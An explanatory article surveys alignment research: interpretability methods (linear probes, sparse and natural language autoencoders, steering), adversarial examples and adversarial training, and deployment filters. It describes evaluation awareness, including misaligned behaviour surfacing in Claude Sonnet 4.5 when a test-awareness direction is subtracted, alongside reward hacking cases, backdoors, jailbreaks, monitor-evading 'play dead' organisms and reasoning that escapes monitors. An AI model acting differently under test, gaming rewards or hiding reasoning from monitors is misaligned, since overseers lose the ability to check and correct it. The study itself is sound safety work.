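# Interpretability, adversarial robustness and deployment in AI alignment

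## Three kinds of safety work and the terms they share

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Three kinds of technical work contribute to it. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Work on adversarial robustness tries to make a model withstand inputs designed to defeat its safeguards, which are any measures, inside or around the model, meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Deployment work concerns running a model safely for users, at a cost and error rate they will tolerate. All three now deal mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and their methods are hard to understand without some idea of how these programs compute.

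### From text to activations

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, thousands of numbers long in a large model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the previous layer's lists to compute a new list for every token. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer does this in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. A second step processes each token's list separately. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer.

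In symbols, let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ for the token in position t. The next layer computes

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, t)),

where u stands for the update that the layer's two steps produce together. Each layer adds to the existing list, so information from an early layer can remain readable further up. After the last layer the model turns the activation of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and an answer grows in this way one token at a time.

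The update u depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, developers feed the model a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction to reduce the error. This stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. A chatbot's manners and refusals come largely from this stage.

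When a trained model refuses a request for weapons, the refusal comes from its weights, so developers have no written rule to look up when it fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. These mechanisms can be very different from the ones a person would use. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and only afterwards worked out that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms.

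### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A tester can observe only a finite set of outputs on a finite set of inputs, not the propensity itself, and this evidence can mislead in several ways.

A model may give the right answer for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would score perfectly on a test set of similar photographs. A model can also behave correctly in training while pursuing the wrong goal. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the player should collect a coin. In training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters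 moved it, the agent often ran to the end and left the coin behind. The training record could not have shown whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to get to the end, because both goals produced the same behaviour there.

Worse, a model may behave differently because it is in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so, is usually called evaluation awareness. Behaving differently in a test need not involve anything like malice. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever a monitor was running and behaved otherwise once it stopped, because selection favoured whatever passed the check.

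Adversarial robustness concerns attackers, who search for inputs that make a model fail rather than just sampling inputs as a test does. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request under 99.9% of phrasings. An attacker who made a thousand independent random tries would still find a phrasing that works with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

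Finally, conditions in use may differ from those in testing even without an attacker. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on (with distribution p₀) and the data it receives in use (with distribution p*). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and, more dangerously, is often highly confident in its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well often on p* and to detect when it is performing badly.

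Statisticians can partly correct for this if only the mix of inputs changes and the right answer y to each input x stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). A tester can then weight each test case by p*(x)/p₀(x) to estimate performance in use from old data. Amodei and colleagues point out that the estimate is highly variable unless the two distributions are close, and that the assumption of unchanged answers cannot be tested. An attacker makes the estimate less reliable still by seeking out inputs that are rare under p₀. Changes in the inputs also affect safety checks that are themselves trained models, which can fail silently on unfamiliar data. These include most of the monitors that companies place around language models.

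### What each strand asks

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes to produce its output. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would require a nearly complete account of the network, which is a much higher standard than the practical one. A tool that reliably flags one dangerous property meets the practical standard, though it may leave everything else unexplained. Interpretability tools include probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect one property, and autoencoders, which rewrite activations in a form that people can read more easily.

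Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep to its intended behaviour when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For language models, the best-known case is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Robustness is judged by the model's worst-case behaviour, whereas ordinary testing measures the average. It also depends on which attacks are permitted. Much early research allowed the attacker only tiny changes to a harmless input. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that real attackers aren't bound by this limit, since malware that evades a detector has succeeded whatever it looks like.

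Deployment work studies whether a whole system stays safe and usable once people rely on it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A filter must use little enough compute to run on all traffic, and it must raise few false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues call for detectors that meet this second requirement while still catching most hazards, since operators who see too many false alarms suffer "alarm fatigue". A probe can begin as an interpretability tool, but when a company runs it on every request, it becomes part of a deployed system and a target for attackers.

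### Two sources of danger

Harm from a language model can start with the user or with the model. A malicious user adjusts the input until the model gives help it would normally refuse. A model whose own aims or habits are bad can do harm even when the user is innocent. Such habits may be mundane. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a real agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

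The distinction matters because it changes which evidence a defender can trust. A user who types into a chat window affects the model's activations only through the text, so the activations can provide fairly independent evidence of what the user is asking for. If the defender suspects the model instead, its answers, its written reasoning and perhaps its activations are not independent evidence, because the model produces them. Defenses against one threat also work poorly against the other. A filter that looks for dangerous requests will miss a model that sabotages a harmless one, and a model that faithfully does what its user wants is no protection when the user wants a weapon. Ji and colleagues note that such a model might even count as aligned with that user while posing a serious threat to everyone else.

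Some cases fit more than one category. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an adversary plants during training, for instance by adding doctored examples to the data, and later activates with a chosen trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The fault is in the model's weights, like other flaws learned in training, but an adversary put it there and exploits it through the input.

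### How the field came to group these problems

Amodei and colleagues, at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They listed five problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking (as with the vision-disabling robot), supervising a system when checking every action is impractical, exploring safely while learning, and coping with distribution shift, where inputs are unfamiliar. They did not include hostile inputs in this list. Near the end, they named security, abuse and transparency, which is close to what people now call interpretability, among "related problems". In a footnote there, they distinguished security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, from abuse, where the adversary controls the system and uses it to attack others. Jailbreaks of public chatbots blur this distinction,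 since the attacker defeats a legitimate system to use it as a tool.

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues listed four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness now included adversaries as well as rare events. Monitoring covered detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour in deployed models, and systemic safety covered a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the newer list the broader of the two for this reason. Interpretability still had no heading of its own. The closest topic was the search for hidden functionality, which came under monitoring. Alignment was defined narrowly as building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, and robustness was a separate problem.

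Ji and colleagues made interpretability and robustness part of alignment by naming them among its four objectives, alongside controllability and ethicality. Deployment is not one of the four, but it comes up throughout what they call assurance and governance, the work of checking and regulating a system before and after release.

The distinction between alignment and robustness is partly a matter of vocabulary. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, observes that the meaning of alignment varies across the literature, while narrower terms such as robustness are more widely shared. But the distinction also affects how we describe a jailbroken model. Ji and colleagues hold that an aligned model ought to refuse harmful requests even under attack, but they also allow that malicious use might not be a failure of alignment at all. These statements are consistent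 only if we specify whose intentions count, because a jailbroken model acts against its developer's intentions but in line with its user's. The definition in Bengio and colleagues allows either reading, because the relevant intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In practice, a model can be easy to trick despite having good aims, or have bad aims even though no outsider can trick it.

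### Errors, attacks and access

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, such as a nurse's question about the safe dose of a drug. A false negative is a harmful case that it misses, such as a disguised request for a weapon. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases missed. Most filters give each case a score and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate only by raising the other.

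Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% catches 90 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to only about one in twelve.

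Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. For example, a company might pay outside specialists to spend a month before release trying to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, while a failed attempt is weaker evidence whose strength depends on the team's skill, time and access.

There are two main levels of access to a model. White-box access includes the model's internals, so an engineer at the developer can read the activations behind any answer. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, which is what a customer using a chat window has. Many effective attacks assume full access, as Hendrycks and colleagues remark, though limited access is sometimes the more realistic assumption. A developer that keeps its model private may be able to defend it in part by limiting queries. This defence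 no longer works once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them has white-box access.

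## How researchers read a model's activations

With white-box access, researchers can copy the activation h(ℓ, t) for any token at any layer, which is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to interpret these numbers. Researchers can start with a concept, such as "this text is about medicine", and look for the part of the network that represents it. Or they can break the network into components without choosing them beforehand, work out what each one does, and test the descriptions. Linear probes start from a concept, while sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders are meant to show what an activation contains without a concept chosen beforehand.

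### Linear probes

Much of this work assumes that models represent features, which are properties of the input or of the model's reasoning, as directions in the space of possible activations. If a model represents "about medicine" as a direction, activations for medical text lie further along it than activations for other text. Researchers use linear probes to look for such directions.

To train one, researchers collect texts and label each with y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it does not. They run the model on every text, save the activation x at a chosen layer and token, and fit the formula

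p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ then squeezes w·x + b into the range between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty small. The penalty is −log p for a text with the property and −log(1 − p) for a text without it. The language model's weights stay fixed. Running the finished probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed x.

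Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training produced a medicine probe with weights w = (2, −1, 0) and bias b = −1. For a text with x = (1.5, 0.5, 3), w·x is 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives the text an 82% chance of being medical. For a text with x = (0.5, 1, 3), w·x is 0, adding b gives −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the chance is 27%. The third number is the largest in both activations, but it doesn't affect the result because its weight is zero.

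A probe can score well without detecting the intended concept. A linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, even a random one, unless the points line up in a special way. A probe on activations of 5,000 numbers could therefore perfectly fit labels assigned to 1,000 texts by coin flip, so only its accuracy on texts held back from training is informative. Even that accuracy can mislead, because if the medical texts in the collection are also the most formal, a probe that detects formality could also score well at identifying medical texts. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues hold that probes need carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts.

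They also warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Suppose the later layers of the three-number model compute the answer from the third number alone. The probe reads the topic correctly from the first two numbers, but changing them would not affect the answer. Real activations can hold a lot of unused information like this, since whatever an early layer wrote can remain in them.

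*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk of false findings to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as predictors of social emotion because it did not correct for the number of places tested. At a 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives. The paper cites findings that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

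A probe can learn to tell topics apart even in an untrained network, because different words produce different activations there too. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against an explicit alternative and to state how uncertain it is. For the medicine probe, a natural alternative is that the words alone account for its accuracy. Researchers could test this by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Only the difference in accuracy between the two probes would be evidence about what the model had learned.

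### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the features that its training labels mark. Researchers who don't yet know which features to look for need a method that produces its own list. The model's neurons, the individual units inside each layer, don't easily serve as that list because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common but now disputed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, another network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features.

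Training needs many activations but no labels. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature and most entries should be zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a direction that belongs to one feature and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise

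‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of f, so it penalises using many features or large feature values. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly using meaningless mixtures.

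A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty affects which features the autoencoder uses. Let x = (3, 4), let b = 0, and let the available directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write x as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of the third alone, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct x exactly, so the single feature gives the lower total loss. The penalty also introduces a small error. If the third feature has strength f, the total loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2, slightly below the true value. Developers also have to limit the length of each direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser.

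Training doesn't label the directions, so a person or a language model names each feature based on what the passages where it is most active seem to have in common. That label may be wrong for passages where the feature is less active. The autoencoder may also have no feature for a concept that matters.

The reconstruction also leaves out some of the information in x, so a running model's predictions get worse when researchers replace x with x̂ at even a single layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published scores understated the damage because they measured the rise in prediction loss on a linear scale. Each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so a rise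 from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Later autoencoders may lose less, but converting the loss into computing power is still a useful way to check claims that a reconstruction is nearly complete.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted how it had measured progress. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team had sought better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would be more robust than an ordinary linear probe, because people could interpret those features, and so would do better on data unlike its training data. This prediction was mostly wrong.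 Results were similarly poor on unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a model.

The failure on unfamiliar data likely occurred because x̂ leaves out part of x that an ordinary probe can use. If so, an autoencoder adds little when researchers already have a well-defined property and good labels for it. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and research on them continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included early work on a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

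### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes activations in ordinary prose rather than as a list of features. Its natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into a text description, and the activation reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design.

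The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of the activation h and contains one special token. The researchers replace that token's usual list of numbers with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z, a few short passages long. The reconstructor receives only z, not h or the original text. It has only the first ℓ layers of the model's architecture, where ℓ is the layer that h came from. A learned formula then turns its last activation into the reconstruction ĥ.

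A copy of the model produces nonsense when asked to describe an activation, because it has never seen one in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to describe what a language model "must be thinking about" where the text stops. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its descriptions are guesses. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

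In the next stage the two models train together to reduce the reconstruction error. The difficulty is that descriptions consist of words. The features in a sparse autoencoder are numbers, so an algorithm can calculate how a slight change to the encoder would alter the error. There is no slight change between one word and another. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. In the version for openly available models, it samples a group of descriptions for each activation, and each earns the reward

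r = −‖h − ĥ‖².

Training then favours the descriptions that did best within their group. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with h as the target. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

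where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many cases. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The supervised stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

None of this rewards the verbalizer for being truthful, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code that hides information in word choice or order. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the usable information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. But in early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text even as their scores rose. The verbalizer could also have scored well by copying out the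 input. It sometimes quotes a sentence, but it cannot copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many activations come from longer passages.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained information they expected to find, such as a user's occupation when the conversation revealed it. On five such tests, autoencoders for three Claude models scored higher as their reconstructions improved, though some gains were small. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The descriptions therefore became more informative with training, but a language model given only the original text would probably also do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the text would miss.

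### Why fluent descriptions can be false

Natural language autoencoders often produce explanations that contain fabricated claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation described a citation of a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare such claims with the input text. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study by outside researchers, reports that for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes held up, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. This kind of check works only for claims about the input. Researchers most want claims about what the model was thinking, but there are no known correct answers to compare those with.

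*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes an experiment in which an autoencoder learned to reconstruct activations well from descriptions that mostly didn't fit the text. The experimenters trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. They also trained a control that started from normal descriptions. After supervised training, the version that started from false descriptions explained 33% of the variance and the control explained 61%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 68% and 70%, but 99.3% of the claims made by the version that started from false descriptions were still implausible given the text.

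The experimenters suggest two explanations. A few true words may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses, since Claude nearly always quoted the final word of a passage correctly even when it was making up the rest. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each description, the one about the final word, reached 67%. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, even though they would mislead anyone who read them.

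The control did badly too. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstruction improved. These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, and the Opus 4.6 version was accurate far more often. But it also had a lower reconstruction score than the control (0.61 against 0.70), so the score is a poor guide to how much a description can be trusted.

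The experimenters added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to each starting description, and reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. Training of this kind seems to remove useless statements much more reliably than false ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with the problem by reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also tried deleting claims one at a time. Removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. A deeper worry is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might infer something that the activation does not contain. This is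 less of a risk with a linear probe, which is too simple to infer much on its own.

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, so reading every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. Training is also slow. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The method therefore suits close study of selected passages, where it has given auditors leads that they confirmed by other means.

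### Steering as a causal check

All three methods can find information that the model does not use. To learn whether it matters, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a direction v to the activation while the model is running,

h → h + αv,

and observe how its behaviour changes as they vary the strength α. The direction can come from a probe's weights w or from a sparse autoencoder's dᵢ. In the three-number model, adding any multiple of w = (2, −1, 0) would change the probe's reading but not the answer, which depends only on the third number. Steering would thus expose a probe that was accurate but irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

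Natural language autoencoders let researchers specify an intervention in words. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions gave them a direction, which they added to the activations only at the end of the first line. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

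The steering succeeded only about half the time, however, and some of the verses were odd. Since the direction came from text containing the word "mouse", it might also have made that word more likely without changing any plan. In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the note. Steering with the resulting direction made odd answers more common, and worked better than a random direction. The edit didn't involve a number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's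 public interface.

A comparison with random directions matters because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Even a clean success shows only that the direction can change the behaviour, not that the model ordinarily produces it that way. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may not use the information or the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer. The researchers also tried replacing the activation in the couplet entirely with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5. In Haiku, they intervened at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

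### Two laboratories change direction

Steering can be useful before anyone fully understands the mechanism behind it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues used this as their leading example when they explained why Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and adopted an approach they called "pragmatic interpretability".

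The approach begins with a goal that matters for safety, such as testing models that can recognise tests. Researchers then choose a proxy task, which gives them an objective measure of progress towards the goal. For evaluation awareness, the task might be to make a model act as though a test were real. They try simple methods before elaborate ones and judge probes, steering directions and better prompts alike by their results on the task. They accept whichever method works best, even if it has nothing to do with interpretability as usually understood. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that the field's practical successes came from useful but very incomplete understanding, and that anything close to full reverse-engineering still seemed far off. They did not call for the ambitious work to stop, but Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably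 dead.

Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes what models do at other levels of detail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text looks more tractable.

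Newer models have made reading activations more urgent. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this works less well if the model does more of its reasoning internally. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team does not yet consider its tools for turning activations into text reliable enough to be a main defence, which is consistent with how often natural language autoencoders produce false statements.

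### The case for full understanding

The pragmatic turn drew objections as soon as DeepMind's team announced it. One commenter argued that nobody can trace in advance how a major scientific discovery will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so either. Researchers who must justify each project by its likely effect within ten years will tend to avoid the questions that lead to deep discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if nobody ever "solves" alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* left interpretability off its 2021 list on purpose, according to one co-author, because he doubted this line of research. He added that the research's disappointing results had been foreseeable.

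A more specific objection is that proxy tasks push the field toward work that scores well, whether or not it explains anything. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this happens because interpretability methods carry extra overhead but must compete on the same measure with methods that never look inside the model. It also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the statement may be invented.

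Fully understanding a model would also provide assurance that the practical tools cannot. A probe detects the property it was trained on, and a natural language autoencoder's output covers only what it can express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even though a method that examines the mechanism can find it. To show that a model contains no unknown backdoor, researchers would need a nearly complete account of its workings, and Nanda and colleagues may be right that such an account is far off.

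In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and stresses that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines a job.

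testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. By Bushnaq's reasoning, though, even a small rise in loss can represent a considerable amount of lost computing power. Goodfire also found that automatically written explanations could predict when neurons would fire. It is harder to predict what the whole model will do on an unfamiliar input, because that depends on how thousands of neurons act together. And as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the findings hold for models whose architecture is secret.

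## How attacks on models work and what training against them achieves

Nobody can yet predict what a whole model will do on an unfamiliar input, so an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. Researchers first studied such searches in image classifiers, which take a picture's pixels as numbers and return a label such as "dog". The mathematics is simpler for image classifiers than for language models, and developers later adapted the training methods from this research to text.

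### Why many tiny changes add up

By 2014, researchers could make adversarial inputs by altering photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, yet good classifiers mislabelled them with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that even a very simple classifier would have this weakness.

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b, as a linear probe does, and answers "dog" if the score is above zero and "cat" if it is below. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most effective attack raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score up. The total increase is

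ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁.

If an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the weights have size 0.01, and ε = 0.02, the score increases by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2.0, enough to move it from −1 to +1. The classifier now labels a picture of a cat as "dog", although no pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range.

Random noise of the same size would almost never do this. Each pixel would move the score up or down by 0.0002, and most of these changes would cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.02. The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while that of noise grows only with the square root of that number. A classifier can therefore do very well on photographs with random noise and still fail on photographs altered by an attack.

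Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. A deep network has no single list of weights to use as w, but a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. The attack uses those slopes instead. This one-step attack made a deeper network misread 89.4% of digits. Images made to fool one network often fooled another, so an attacker could prepare them on their own network without white-box access to the target.

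The argument is exact for a linear classifier but only partly explains deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly close to an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. High dimensions still give an attacker many small changes to combine, but something about trained networks must make certain directions unusually effective. One rival explanation is that networks rely on patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse.

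### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. E is an average over images, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging permitted change δ, and the outer minimum is the defender's search for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

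Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and moves the image back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. They trained the network on the resulting images and generated new ones as the weights changed.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network got 95.2% of unaltered test images right. The adversarially trained network got 87.3% right, and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Results were much better on MNIST, a collection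 of handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under attack. But digits are an easy case, since nearly every pixel is black or white.

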